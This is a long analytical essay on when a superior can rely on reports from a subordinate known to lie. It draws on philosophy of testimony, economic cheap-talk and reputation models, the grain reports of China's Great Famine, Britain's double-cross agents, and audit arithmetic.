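In Lackey's reverse example, Jill has seen an orca and says so, but she is promoting a whale-watching business and would have said so even if she hadn't. She knows her statement is true, but it is still almost worthless as evidence. Bertha is a better source on local wildlife than Jill.

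Philosophers disagree about whether the knowledge Henry gets from Bertha is distinctively testimonial. Paul Faulkner (2009), in a review of Lackey's *Learning from Words*, accepts that people can learn from Bertha by treating her like a thermometer, but he says that this is ordinary inductive evidence. Those who defend the examples reply that Henry isn't reasoning about Bertha's reliability and believes her exactly as he would believe an honest person. The dispute matters to the theory of testimony but not much to the minister, who can use a reliable source either way.

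Aaron Zimmerman (2008), in another review of the same book, makes an objection that does bear on the minister. He agrees that students can learn from a teacher who doesn't believe the lesson, but he thinks that liars, flatterers and schemers vastly outnumber people who speak insincerely but accurately, so a sensible listener will be wary of a speaker who doesn't believe what they are saying. This seems right as a guide to strangers, but it is weaker against a long record of accurate reports. Even so, an insincere speaker's accuracy may not last. If someone replaced the faulty gauge with a good one, a sincere engineer's reports would improve, but the insincere engineer's would all be a metre too high. So the minister needs to know why an insincere speaker has been right before expecting the accuracy to continue.

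### When the speaker might easily have lied

Fricker's paper contains a much stricter requirement. On a widely held view, a true belief isn't knowledge if the person could easily have formed a similar false belief in the same way. To gain knowledge from testimony, a hearer must therefore be able to detect and reject any false statements they might easily encounter. If the engineer might easily lie, the minister can't gain knowledge even from the engineer's true reports unless the minister would notice the lies.

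The filter has to be better in some surroundings than in others. Fricker imagines Ella, a teenager whose friends rarely lie and look guilty when they do, so she can always tell. When she moves to a school full of practised liars, she becomes easy to fool, although she is as perceptive as before. But a sensible hearer also considers the speaker's record, whether this sort of person is usually truthful about this sort of subject, and whether the speaker has a motive to lie, so a filter needn't depend on reading faces. The known-limits view relies on these same facts. If the engineer lies only to outsiders, a minister who believes the engineer's reports to the ministry and ignores the press statements has an effective filter.

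Fricker herself doubts that the strict condition is correct. In her example, Cyril's wife Maud usually comes home late because she has been working, but occasionally because she has been with her lover. Either way, she tells him she was at the office. She has been honest throughout their marriage until now, and Cyril suspects nothing. Fricker's intuition is that when Maud really was working, Cyril knows it, even though she might easily have lied and he would have believed her. But Fricker adds that if he finds out about the affair, he can no longer rationally be so confident, even on the evenings when Maud is telling the truth.

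The minister has already found out, so Fricker's generosity towards Cyril doesn't help. Continuing to feel confident wouldn't help the minister either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguish doubts that hearers have from doubts that their evidence should give them, and either kind is enough to remove justification.

The engineer's case differs from Maud's in an important way, however. Maud says "I was at the office" to Cyril both when it is true and when it is a lie. The engineer's known lies were assurances to reporters that the dam had no faults, so the reporters are in Cyril's position. The minister is more like a colleague of Maud's who knows about the affair and wonders whether to believe her when she says that a client is about to go bankrupt. The affair gives the colleague some reason for caution, but it doesn't show that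 Maud might easily lie about clients.

### Misleading without lying

Zack M. Davis (2019), in *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases*, replied to Yudkowsky that people seldom need outright lies to mislead, because they can choose which truths to mention, use ambiguous words, or hint. Someone who wants to mislead but has promised not to lie will drift towards whichever of these methods the promise allows, and may feel honest throughout.

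Davis's main example comes from Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, in which a government institute wants to discredit a new alloy that has passed every test. The institute announces that a sudden fissure "may" appear after heavy use, and that an unknown molecular reaction can't be entirely discounted. Davis imagines the scientist who drafted this checking whether each sentence is literally true, and correctly concluding that it is. An engineer could frighten a minister in the same way by writing that a dam's failure within a day can't be ruled out, which is true of any dam.

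Yudkowsky's rule partly addresses this, because it requires speakers to be honest about when they would mislead as well as when they would lie. That helps only with deception the speaker is aware of. Davis thinks much deception isn't conscious, and an engineer can't disclose a habit they haven't noticed. Still, Davis concedes that a ban on literal falsehood constrains people most when they are dealing with enemies, since someone who can only select harmful truths is less dangerous than someone who can also invent harmful falsehoods. The ban would help the minister for the same reason. If the engineer never tells the ministry literal falsehoods, the minister can ask for a flat yes or no on whether the instruments show the dam failing, which leaves the engineer little room to mislead by hinting.

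### Which side of the limit the minister is on

Even if the limits are real and the minister knows them, the minister still has to know whether today's conversation falls within them. Using the original figures for the dam, suppose that the engineer's false-alarm rate within the limits is 0.001, so that a report makes failure about 47% likely. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the minister has become one of the people the engineer would deceive, perhaps because of a quarrel over the budget, and that the false-alarm rate would then be 0.1.

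In a million such days, the engineer gives 900 true alarms. There are about 900 false alarms on days when the minister is within the limits, and 9,990 on the far fewer days when the minister is outside them. The probability of failure, given the report, falls to about 7.6%.

Hearing the report also raises the minister's estimate of the chance that the engineer would deceive them from 10% to about 86%, because an engineer who would deceive the minister raises the alarm much more often than one who would not. A minister who reasons, "We have always got on well, so I am probably not someone they would lie to", is therefore wrong to treat the report as 47% likely to be true.

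The minister has to be very sure of being within the limits to recover most of the lost credibility. The probability of failure is about 31% if the chance of being outside them is 1%, and about 45% if that chance is 0.1%. Few working relationships justify that much confidence, particularly when money or jobs are at stake.

But how far the minister can trust this report depends on what the engineer would lie about. The false-alarm rate of 0.1 is based on the assumption that an engineer who deceives the minister would invent failures, whereas the known lies all hid faults. If the engineer only hides bad news from the minister, as from others, false alarms may be no more frequent than before, and this report will be almost as credible as if the limit had held. The minister should therefore be most worried about exceptions to the limit that would give the engineer a reason to raise a false alarm.

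### Lying about the exceptions

The engineer could be asked about such exceptions in advance. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post recommended lying in response to such questions. Faced with the Gestapo, the commenter would claim to have taken a vow of absolute truthfulness and confess to a minor crime to make the claim convincing. Another reader replied that this would fail against an officer who knew the code, because a person who kept it would have declined to answer. In Yudkowsky's version of the scene, the officer says that a sworn assurance would have made him send twice as many men to search the house. The second reader accepted that lying would probably work better except in the unusual situation where both sides know the code and know that the other does.

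How much the minister can learn from the engineer's answer depends on how often people lie about when they would lie. Suppose the minister asked last year whether the engineer would ever invent a failure to win a dispute with the ministry, and the engineer said no. If engineers who would do so always deny it, as the commenter advises, the minister learns nothing from the answer and the probability of failure stays at 7.6%. If only one in five of them would deny it, the chance that this engineer is one of them falls from 10% to about 2.2%, and the probability of failure rises to about 22%. These figures are invented, but they show that meta-honesty could be useful even if people practise it imperfectly. In *Reflections on 4 years of meta-honesty* (2025), the pseudonymous GradientDissenter describes the hope behind the practice as having the benefits of great honesty without the worst drawbacks.

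### The exception for emergencies

Most people would allow themselves to lie when many lives depend on it. This is a decent answer under the code, but it would be disastrous for the minister. Suppose the engineer believes that the dam will fail within the next five years and that the ministry will never pay for repairs unless something frightens it. An engineer who would lie to save the valley might then announce that the dam will collapse within a day. The minister would hear the same warning whether the danger was a day or five years away and couldn't tell which was true, just as Yudkowsky's friend couldn't tell an evening at home from one spent hiding a fugitive. Yudkowsky concludes more generally elsewhere that if others can guess you would lie when the fate of the world is at stake, they won't be able to rely on what you say at that moment.

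Sharing a goal doesn't remove the problem. In the discussion about the hidden family, someone asked how a scientist could convince a Nazi general that a new bomb might destroy the world. Neither wants that, but the general knows that the scientist would also like to stop him from bombing anyone, so he would suspect a trick. One participant concluded that the scientist must never falsely claim that a bomb would end the world, even to prevent its use, because scientists need to be believed when the claim is true.

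The engineer could adopt a similar rule and promise never to lie about imminent failure, even to save lives. Keeping that promise could leave the dam unrepaired in a year when a lie really was the only way to get the work done. The minister would also find the promise hard to test, because an engineer may go a whole career without facing that choice. Yudkowsky himself says that enough pressure can make people violate their own ethics, and that they can't always predict how much it will take. An engineer could make the promise sincerely in a quiet year and still break it when the reservoir is full and the repair budget has been cancelled.

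## The view that incentives matter more than character

Because pressure can break even a sincere promise, some people conclude that a superior should worry less about a subordinate's honesty than about what the subordinate stands to gain. On this view, an honest person with a strong enough reason to lie is a worse source than a habitual liar who has no reason to. Uviller took a similar view of witnesses in court. Economists have modeled the idea mathematically, mostly by assuming that people say whatever serves them best and then asking when a listener could still learn something from them.

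### Cheap talk

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and that nobody can check. In the standard model, a sender who knows some fact, such as the state of a dam, sends a message about it to a receiver who doesn't. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The sender chooses whichever message leads to the action they like best, and the receiver interprets it with that in mind. The two are in equilibrium when neither could do better by changing only their own behaviour.

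Every game of this kind has an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores the messages. If the minister ignores the engineer's reports, the engineer has no reason to make them depend on the state of the dam. And if the reports don't depend on the dam, the minister is right to ignore them. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and it exists even when both people want exactly the same thing. A ministry could be stuck in one if it has stopped listening to its engineers and they have therefore stopped trying to be accurate, even though everyone would gain from getting out.

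A better equilibrium may also exist if the two have enough interests in common. Suppose the engineer wants an evacuation if, and only if, the dam is failing. Telling the truth is then the engineer's best choice, and the minister can believe the report even if the engineer has often lied to the press. But an engineer who needs an evacuation to save their department would report a failure whatever the state of the dam, so the only equilibrium is a babbling one.

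In most cases, the interests of sender and receiver partly match. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel 1982) showed that the sender will then be truthful but vague. In equilibrium, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth lies in. In 2013, Sobel surveyed the large literature that followed.

An invented example shows why vagueness helps. Suppose faults in the dam vary in severity from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and the minister wants to spend an amount equal to the severity. The engineer always wants to spend 10 more than that. If the minister trusted exact figures, the engineer would add 10 to each. The minister would learn to subtract 10, the engineer would start adding 20, and the figures would soon be useless. But the engineer can credibly report faults below 30 as "minor" and faults above 30 as "serious". The minister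 then spends 15 on a minor fault and 65 on a serious one, the middle of each range. At severity 30, the engineer would like to spend 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. The engineer therefore prefers 15 for any fault below 30 and 65 for any fault above it, and has no reason to use the wrong word. If the engineer wanted to spend only 1 more than the minister, they could use up to seven grades. If the difference were 25 or more, no report could convey anything about severity.

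So the minister may be able to rely on an engineer to distinguish routine faults from serious ones, but learn very little from the words "within a day". Those words are not credible if an engineer who saw a slightly less urgent danger would also want the valley cleared.

### Friends, enemies and a good record

The minister often doesn't know how far the engineer's interests match their own. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, analysed a situation in which a receiver is unsure of a sender's motives and can judge them only from what the sender does. The sender may be a friend, who wants the receiver to choose correctly, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The sender and receiver face a series of decisions, some more important than others. Each time, the sender learns which of two equally likely possibilities is true and reports one of them. The receiver acts, and then finds out whether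 the report was true.

In Sobel's model, a friend always tells the truth. An enemy would like to lie, but a discovered lie reveals them as an enemy, and the receiver won't believe them again. An enemy can therefore benefit from telling the truth for a while to gain the receiver's trust, then lying when an important decision is at stake. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) describes Sobel's result as an incentive "for partnerships to last until someone cashes in".

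A case with two decisions shows how this works. The first, such as whether to close a footpath below the dam, has a stake of 1, and the second has a stake of 100. The minister thinks there is a 70% chance that the engineer is a friend. An enemy gains the whole stake if the minister chooses wrongly and nothing otherwise. After catching a lie, the minister has to guess at the second decision and is wrong half the time.

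| Enemy's plan | Gain from the first decision | Expected gain from the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie at once | 1 | 50 | 51 |
| Tell the truth, then lie | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The enemy does better by waiting, so both types tell the truth about the footpath. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an engineer who told the truth there is a friend is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3), which is still 70%. By the time of the large decision, the engineer has a spotless record, but the minister knows no more about the engineer's motives than at the start. Following the report is still the best choice, but the report will be false 30% of the time.

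If the large decision came first, the enemy would lie immediately, because 100 now plus half of 1 later is more than 1 later. An engineer who told the truth about that decision would have shown that they were a friend. In general, the enemy lies at the first decision only if the first stake is more than half the second. A minister reviewing the files should therefore give little weight to hundreds of accurate reports about footpaths, and more to a single accurate report made when a lie would have been very profitable.

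The dam is a harder case than Sobel's in one respect. Sobel's two possible facts are equally likely, so a 70% chance that the source is a friend makes the report 70% likely to be true. The prior probability of a dam failure is far below 50%. With the earlier figures for friendly and hostile engineers, a 30% chance that the engineer is hostile reduces the probability of failure, given the report, to about 0.6%.

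Sobel's receiver also finds out for certain who has lied. The minister may not, even after seeing whether the dam fails within a day. If it is still standing, the engineer can say that the rain stopped in time or that a gauge was faulty, and this may be true. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992) extended Sobel's model to senders whose own information is unreliable, and found that they can manipulate people repeatedly without ever being fully found out. Suppose friendly engineers are wrong in 10% of their reports and hostile ones in 50%. A single wrong report then reduces the chance that the engineer is a friend from 70% to about 32%, whereas in Sobel's model it would reduce it to zero.

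### Reputation in a hierarchy

These results should worry anyone who promotes people for reliability. A subordinate usually earns promotion by reporting accurately on small matters, so when he reaches a post where a lie could do great harm, his record looks the same as an enemy's would. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study secret intelligence sources, report that in earlier models trust-building typically comes first and exploitation later. A superior should also be more careful when the relationship is about to end, because an engineer who retires next month, or whose department will close, has little further use for the minister's trust.

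But the superior benefits from the enemy's patience until the end comes. Salonen and Wiberg give the example of a trade union board that chooses a chair for each of five terms. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board each term. A more capable one is worth 1 if they follow the board's preferred policy and 0 if they don't, and the board thinks there is only a one-third chance that they share its aims. For a single term, the board would choose the safe candidate. Over five terms, the capable candidate follows the board's policy for the first three whatever their aims, because they want to keep the job. One with opposed aims follows their own policy with probability one half in the fourth term and certainly in the fifth. The board expects a total of about 4.2, compared with 2.5 from the safe candidate. Similarly, a ministry might get years of accurate reports from an engineer who secretly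 wishes it harm, as long as the post is worth keeping. The ministry benefits from those years, but the minister's problem concerns the one report an enemy would have been waiting for.

The minister could threaten never to believe a subordinate again after a lie. In theory, when people deal with each other repeatedly and the truth eventually comes out, such a threat can support almost any outcome, including complete honesty. But *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) points out that carrying out the threat requires both people to give up communicating, although both would usually gain by starting again. Because they can talk freely, they will probably agree to start again, and a subordinate who expects this has less to fear from lying. The paper proves that if people never carry out punishments they would both rather abandon, the person receiving the reports always falls short of the best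 result that the threat could otherwise have achieved.

A subordinate's concern for reputation can even make an honest report less likely. *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) describes an adviser who has the same goals as the decision maker, but the decision maker suspects that some advisers favour one choice whatever the facts. The honest adviser may lie to avoid looking like one of them, and an adviser who cares enough about reputation conveys no information. An engineer who knows that the ministry suspects its engineers of exaggerating to win money may therefore play down a real danger, so the ministry has less reason to feel reassured when an engineer raises no alarm.

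*Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) found experimentally that concern for credibility restrained advisers who had private reasons to mislead, but that some good advice also went unspoken. Groups of one adviser and five investors played 20 rounds. Investors could profit only from the best three of six grades of project, and only if enough of them joined in, but the adviser did best when everyone invested in any of the top five. Some advisers recommended the two grades that paid only themselves, but advisers typically held back, and investors were more likely to follow those who recommended investment less often. Advisers also often held back on projects that would have paid everyone if enough people had joined. When advisers moved to new groups that knew their history, investors were less likely to follow those who had given more bad advice.

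### Starting small

If a good record on small matters proves so little, a superior might try to design one that proves more. One method, which economists call starting small, is to trust a new subordinate with a little at first and then with gradually more, hoping that the untrustworthy will betray the trust while little is at stake. In Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment*, two partners who are unsure of each other choose how much to risk together over time. In the best arrangements, the stakes generally begin low and grow, and good and bad partners soon become distinguishable. Good partners can cooperate in this way however pessimistic they were about each other at first.

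The stakes have to grow slowly enough that an enemy gains nothing by waiting. In the footpath example they jump from 1 to 100, so the enemy waits. The same comparison applies to any two successive decisions in a longer series, so an enemy will lie at the first opportunity only if each stake is less than double the one before. A ministry that began with a stake of 1 and increased it by 90% each time would need eight decisions before it could safely reach one worth 100. An enemy would lie at the first of the eight, and the ministry would lose only 1.

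That calculation assumes that a caught liar stays on and keeps profiting from the minister's guesses. If the minister dismissed liars, an enemy would have only one lie to use. They would save it for the largest stake, however slowly the stakes grew, unless they were impatient or expected to lose the post first. So a harsher punishment could make the record less informative.

Starting small also requires the superior to control the stakes. A ministry can decide when to let a new engineer sign off repairs, but it can't arrange for small dam failures to come before large ones. Evacuations are so rare that an engineer who reports an imminent collapse will probably never report another.

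The subordinate may have doubts about the superior too. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models a case in which everyone knows what the sender wants, but the receiver's motives are hidden. Some receivers would use the information as the sender wishes, and others are biased. A biased receiver who acts on the bias reveals it and gets no more useful information, so they have a reason to behave well at first. When the possible bias is large and the receiver's reputation is poor, both do best by starting with small decisions and moving to larger ones. The greater the possible conflict, the smaller the first stakes and the faster they grow. The sender tells the whole truth in every period as long as the receiver has always acted as the sender wanted.

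Neither side in this model wants the sender to find out at once which kind of receiver they are dealing with. The sender gains from being able to inform even a biased receiver, and loses that ability once the bias is known. For the dam, this suggests looking at the minister's record as well as the engineer's. If earlier ministers used frank reports to decide whom to blame for the faults, even an engineer who shares the ministry's aims could have learnt to say as little as possible.

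### The grain reports of China's Great Famine

China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed between 16 and 30 million people, and it is probably the worst known case of subordinates keeping a catastrophe from their superiors. In 1958 Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise the country rapidly. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how officials competed to please him by reporting miraculous harvests. In June 1958 a commune in Henan reported a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare. By September, officials in Guangdong were reporting about 450 tonnes of rice per hectare.

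Officials' incentives all favoured exaggerating the harvest. Mao promoted enthusiasts, while cautious officials, including the leader of Henan province, lost their posts. In 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the false harvest figures in a letter to Mao, and Mao purged him. All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues give figures exaggerated their 1958 harvests. Shandong overstated its harvest by 308% and Jilin by only 13%, but Jilin specialised in heavy industry, so its leaders may have had less to gain from claiming record harvests. Differences in honesty between officials seem to have mattered much less than the pressure they shared.

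The central government had almost no other way of learning the truth. It had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices couldn't reveal a shortage. It controlled the press, which celebrated the harvests. Local officials ran the statistical bureaus and staged leaders' tours of the countryside. Some officials did report shortages in 1959. The centre told them to find solutions, and a few months later they reported that the problem was under control, although it had become worse.

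In 1959 about 4 million people died, and China exported 4.2 million tonnes of grain, the most in any year of the 1950s or 1960s. About 10 million died in 1960, when the state granaries held 16.5 million tonnes. Nationwide relief began only in 1961.

Fan and colleagues tested whether false reports caused the delay by comparing two decisions about grain. The central government decided how much each province had to send elsewhere, so these transfers should reflect what the centre knew. Provincial officials decided how much of the grain they had collected to sell back to peasants, so these sales should reflect what the provinces knew. In 1959, or even earlier, officials were selling back more grain where the famine was worse, but the centre didn't reduce its demands on the worst-hit provinces until 1961. Fan and colleagues conclude that the provinces knew about the famine and the centre did not.

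But a central government that knew about the deaths and accepted them would have made the same transfers. Fan and colleagues reply that Mao depended on the peasants' support and later reversed his policies. The reversal isn't conclusive, because leaders sometimes abandon a policy when they can no longer hide the harm it does. Their better evidence is that the area sown with grain fell by about 10% in 1959, after Mao proposed planting less. A government that knew it was short of food would hardly have cut planting.

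Other studies put more weight on the system that collected the grain. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* found that regions which produced more food per person had higher death rates. It attributes this to a planned economy that couldn't easily collect or respond to new information. Liu and Zhou (2019), in *Radical Target Setting and China’s Great Famine*, found that unrealistically high targets from the central government led to excessive grain collection and then famine. These accounts are compatible with false reporting, because a superior who announces what the harvest should be also lets subordinates know what false figure to report.

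Mao and his colleagues knew that the harvest figures were inflated. In November 1958 the vice premier for agriculture estimated the harvest at 425 million tonnes, which he thought was conservative, and guaranteed at least 375 million. The real harvest was about 200 million. In a model by the economist Canice Prendergast, workers slant their reports towards their supervisor's opinion, but a supervisor who understands this can correct for it and won't be wrong in any consistent direction. The Chinese leaders corrected far too little, perhaps because they wanted the reported harvests to be real.

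The famine also shows how a superior can use incentives to interpret a report. An official who told Beijing that people were starving had much to lose and very little to gain. Suppose such officials would report a real famine only 5% of the time but invent one only 0.01% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a famine report would be 500, compared with 90 for the dam engineer with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A superior who punishes bad news should therefore take it very seriously when it arrives, and infer almost nothing from not hearing any.

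The same reasoning supports believing the engineer who issued the press denials. If the engineer still has an interest in hiding faults, a warning of collapse goes against that interest, because it admits that the denials were false and invites blame. The minister should then find the warning more convincing than the same one from an engineer who has nothing to hide but wants to win a budget. But an engineer who thinks the faults are about to become public might raise an alarm to look responsible, so the minister has to find out whether the engineer's interest has changed.

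### Hidden motives and the cost of lying

That is often hard to do, because motives can be as hard to observe as the state of a dam. The minister can look up whether the engineer's department faces closure, but may not be able to learn within a day that the engineer owes money to a repair firm or has a grudge against the ministry. In Sobel's model, the receiver starts with a probability that the sender is a friend. The minister will probably base that probability partly on how the engineer has treated people in the past, which is much of what people mean by character. An advantage of audits and penalties is that the superior at least knows about the incentives they create.

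A second objection is that people don't always say whatever benefits them most. In a common experiment, people roll a die in private and get more money for reporting a higher number. The experimenter can't tell whether any individual lied, but can see whether a large group reports too many high numbers. Many people don't report the highest-paying number, as they would if they cared only about money. Eilat and Neeman (2023) cite a 2019 survey by Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond for the extensive experimental evidence that people are averse to lying in itself. These experiments usually involve small sums, while the Chinese officials risked their careers, so the results don't show how many people would resist that sort of pressure.

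Economists have added this reluctance to their models as a psychological cost. In *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei 2020), a sender advises a long series of receivers, each of whom can see how accurate the earlier advice was. The sender always wants the receiver to take the same action, whatever the truth, but every false statement carries a cost whose size only the sender knows. Suppose for now that this cost is always smaller than the gain from a successful lie.

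Suppose the engineer reports each month whether a repair is urgent. It is urgent in 30% of months, and the ministry pays only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the repair is urgent. The engineer always wants the money. If the ministry knew that the engineer didn't mind lying, the engineer could get the money in at most 30% of months, no more than by being honest. But the ministry thinks the engineer may find lying unpleasant. Pei's formula gives the most that a very patient engineer who doesn't mind lying could then get.

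| Highest lying cost the ministry thinks possible, as a share of the gain from a lie | Most months in which the ministry pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 0.4 | about 46% |
| 0.8 | about 56% |
| Just under 1 | about 60% |

At 60%, half of the repairs the ministry pays for aren't urgent, the most it will tolerate. So the more scrupulous the ministry thinks its engineers might be, the more a completely unscrupulous one can take from it. In the equilibria behind Pei's figures, even the engineer most averse to lying lies occasionally. A single lie therefore doesn't identify the worst type, and an engineer who has lost some trust can rebuild it by telling the truth for a while. This is closer to the minister's situation than Sobel's model, in which one discovered lie is conclusive.

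The results change if some engineers find lying so unpleasant that it is never worth it. Pei shows that their presence can leave dishonest engineers worse off. Moderately honest engineers could earn a good reputation by behaving like the strictest ones, so any equilibrium in which they sometimes lie must reward them more. This limits how often they lie, so dishonest engineers who lie are harder to mistake for moderately honest ones.

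If people do dislike lying, the minister can learn something from the engineer's past lies about how strong that dislike is. An engineer who lied to reporters to avoid a day of bad headlines must have found the lie less unpleasant than the headlines. Keeping a whole department open is worth much more than avoiding bad headlines, so the minister can't expect conscience alone to stop the engineer from raising a false alarm to save it. An engineer who had once accepted dismissal rather than sign a false inspection report would deserve more confidence.

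But a person's reluctance to lie may depend on who hears the lie. In Pei's main model, the sender is averse to making any false statement, even one that nobody believes. Eilat and Neeman separate lying from deceiving, and note that a receiver who doesn't believe the sender can't be deceived. An engineer who minds deceiving people, but not saying false things, might have felt little discomfort lying to sceptical reporters and would feel much more lying to a minister who was about to act on the report. Such an engineer would also be less reluctant to lie to a minister who had announced that they no longer believed anything the engineer said.

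## The view that checking should replace trust

People who want checking to replace trust think that superiors should rely on evidence they can check independently wherever possible, and on a subordinate's character and motives only for what is left. Suppose a minister can send a second team into the dam's drainage tunnel to see whether water is washing soil out of the foundations. The team will find the same thing whether or not the engineer is honest, so the minister doesn't need to know how the engineer feels about lying. This approach is harder to apply to the collapse itself, which nobody can inspect in time.

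David Hume traced confidence in witnesses to experience of their truthfulness, but he was less trusting about politics. Brennan (2000), in *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem*, cites Hume's maxim that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man to be a knave who cares only about his own interests. A designer can follow this advice without believing that people are knaves, because the aim is a system that works even if they are. Nobody then needs to determine whether they are knaves.

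The better a check is, the less the character of the person reporting matters. Suppose the prior probability of failure is 1 in 1,000, and an inspection finds a real failure 99% of the time. One engineer's word has a likelihood ratio of 1, which makes it worthless as evidence, and another's has a ratio of 90. The figures below give the probability of failure after an engineer reports one and the inspection confirms it, assuming the inspection's errors are independent of the engineer's.

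| How often the inspection finds a failure in a sound dam | Worthless engineer | Good engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 1,000 | about 50% | about 99% |
| 1 time in 1,000,000 | about 99.9% | about 99.999% |

The minister can ignore the difference between the two engineers with the better inspection, but with the poorer inspection it is the difference between an even chance and near certainty. Even the worthless engineer's report may have been useful, though, because the inspectors might not have gone into the tunnel without it.

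### Britain's double agents

During the Second World War, MI5, Britain's domestic security service, caught German spies and persuaded some of them to send false reports home. J. C. Masterman, an Oxford historian, ran the committee that managed what they sent. The danger was that a spy who had betrayed the Germans might also betray the British. Arthur Owens, an early double agent code-named Snow, had worked for both sides before the war.

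MI5 didn't depend on the agents' honesty. When Owens first sent messages from his prison cell, a warder who was an amateur radio operator watched him. The agents also had a strong incentive to cooperate, since Britain executed nine other spies between December 1940 and December 1941. From 1940, British codebreakers could read some of the messages of the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service. At the end of 1941, Dilly Knox worked out how to read messages enciphered on the Abwehr's version of the Enigma machine, and his section later decrypted about 140,000 of them.

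Many of these messages passed agents' reports on to headquarters, so the British could compare what an agent had sent with how the Germans interpreted it. Norman Holmes Pearson, an American who worked in counter-espionage during the war, calls the enemy's reaction "the test of any plan of deception" in his foreword to Masterman's *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (1972). MI5 could also use the decrypts to keep checking whether its agents had changed sides again.

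The best example is Juan Pujol Garcia, whom MI5 called Garbo. In 1941 he told a British officer that he had tricked the Abwehr into employing him as a spy in Britain, but was really in Lisbon, inventing reports using a tourist guide and library books. The British thought this ludicrous and turned him away. By his own account he was a habitual liar, and a German plant could have told the same story.

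In February 1942 decrypts from the Abwehr's Madrid station began to include reports from an agent, supposedly in Britain, about convoys that didn't exist. He also wrote that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine. Someone writing from Lisbon with a guidebook would make such mistakes. In April the British read his report of an imaginary convoy from Liverpool to Malta, and then German naval orders to intercept it. The Germans would hardly have sent forces after a convoy they knew their own agent had invented. MI5 brought the agent, Pujol, to England three weeks later.

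The Germans' experience shows what can happen without such a check. Pujol eventually claimed to have about 30 sub-agents, all of whom he and MI5 had made up. They probably looked like corroboration to the Abwehr, but every report came from the same office. The British worried constantly that a real German spy they had missed would contradict the double agents, but there was none. On 9 June 1944, three days after the Normandy landings, Pujol reported that the main attack was still to come at Calais, and the Germans held back seven divisions from Normandy for two weeks.

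Checking a subordinate's reports is of little use if the superior explains away bad results. The Germans had some chances to test their agents against events. MI5's double agents repeatedly warned them of an invasion of Norway that never came, and MI5 expected the Abwehr to stop believing them. Each time, the Abwehr decided that the British had fooled the agent or had changed their plans. Masterman wrote that it was "almost fantastically" difficult to discredit a well-established agent.

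### Auditing afterwards

The British could check Pujol's story before they relied on him, but many checks are possible only after the decision has been made. If the minister evacuates the valley and the dam is still standing a month later, investigators can compare the engineer's warning with the instrument records. That check comes too late to help the minister decide whether to evacuate, but an engineer who expects it may decide not to lie. The philosopher Onora O'Neill draws a similar distinction between two uses of accountability in her 2009 talk *What makes a Good Auditor?*. Accountability gives people a reason to behave well because they expect penalties, and it gives others evidence about whom to trust. She thinks a system can succeed at one and fail at the other.

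A short calculation gives the amount of auditing needed to deter a lie. Suppose a lie is worth g to the engineer if nobody discovers it. The ministry audits reports at random with probability p, and an audit always exposes a lie. An exposed liar loses g and also pays a penalty F. The expected value of lying is then:

(1 − p) × g − p × F

Telling the truth gains the engineer nothing and costs nothing, so lying doesn't pay if this is zero or less. Rearranging gives the audit rule:

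p ≥ g / (g + F)

If the engineer would gain 1 from a lie and the penalty is 9, auditing 10% of reports is enough. If the engineer would gain 90 and the penalty is 10, the ministry has to audit 90%. So random spot checks work well against padded expense claims but badly against a lie that would save a whole department. A ministry that audits every kind of report at the same rate will waste effort on trivial reports and audit the important ones too rarely.

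The rule also assumes that an audit always exposes a lie and takes the gain away. If either assumption is false, the ministry needs a higher audit rate.

| Assumption | Gain 1, penalty 9 | Gain 90, penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Audits expose every lie, and the liar loses the gain | 10% | 90% |
| Audits expose only half of lies | 20% | No rate is high enough |
| The liar keeps the gain even after exposure | about 11% | No rate is high enough |

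The last row may describe the dam best. If the engineer wanted to embarrass the minister with a pointless evacuation, an audit can't undo the embarrassment. But if the engineer wanted to save the department, the ministry could still close it after the audit.

The ministry could instead raise the penalty. If it audited only 10% of reports, it would need a penalty of 810 to deter a lie worth 90, which might be more than the engineer has to lose. Heavy penalties also discourage honest warnings if auditors can't tell a lie from a mistake. An engineer who thinks there is a one-in-five chance of collapse should tell the minister. But the dam will hold four times in five, and the auditors may then call the warning a lie.

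Even a perfect audit deters only lies, so false alarms caused by honest mistakes remain. Good audits are also hard to keep up, because a ministry that audits enough to deter every lie will never find one, and its accountants may start to question the expense.

### When silence counts against the speaker

Sometimes the subordinate has evidence that nobody could have faked, such as a sealed laboratory result, and can show it to the superior. Economists call this verifiable disclosure, in which the speaker can leave things out but can't say anything false. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that such a speaker may end up revealing everything. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, explain the argument with a seller who always wants to distinguish their product from worse ones.

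The same reasoning applies to faults in the dam. As in the cheap-talk example, their severity is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the minister spends an amount equal to the expected severity. But this engineer always wants as much money as possible and has a test result that proves the severity.

1. If the engineer never showed the result, the minister would expect a severity of 50 and spend 50. An engineer with a fault worse than 50 would do better by showing it.
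2. The minister would then take silence to mean a severity below 50, and would spend only 25. An engineer with a fault between 25 and 50 would now show the result too.
3. Silence would then mean a severity below 25, and the minister would spend 12.5. The process continues until silence means that there is no fault at all.

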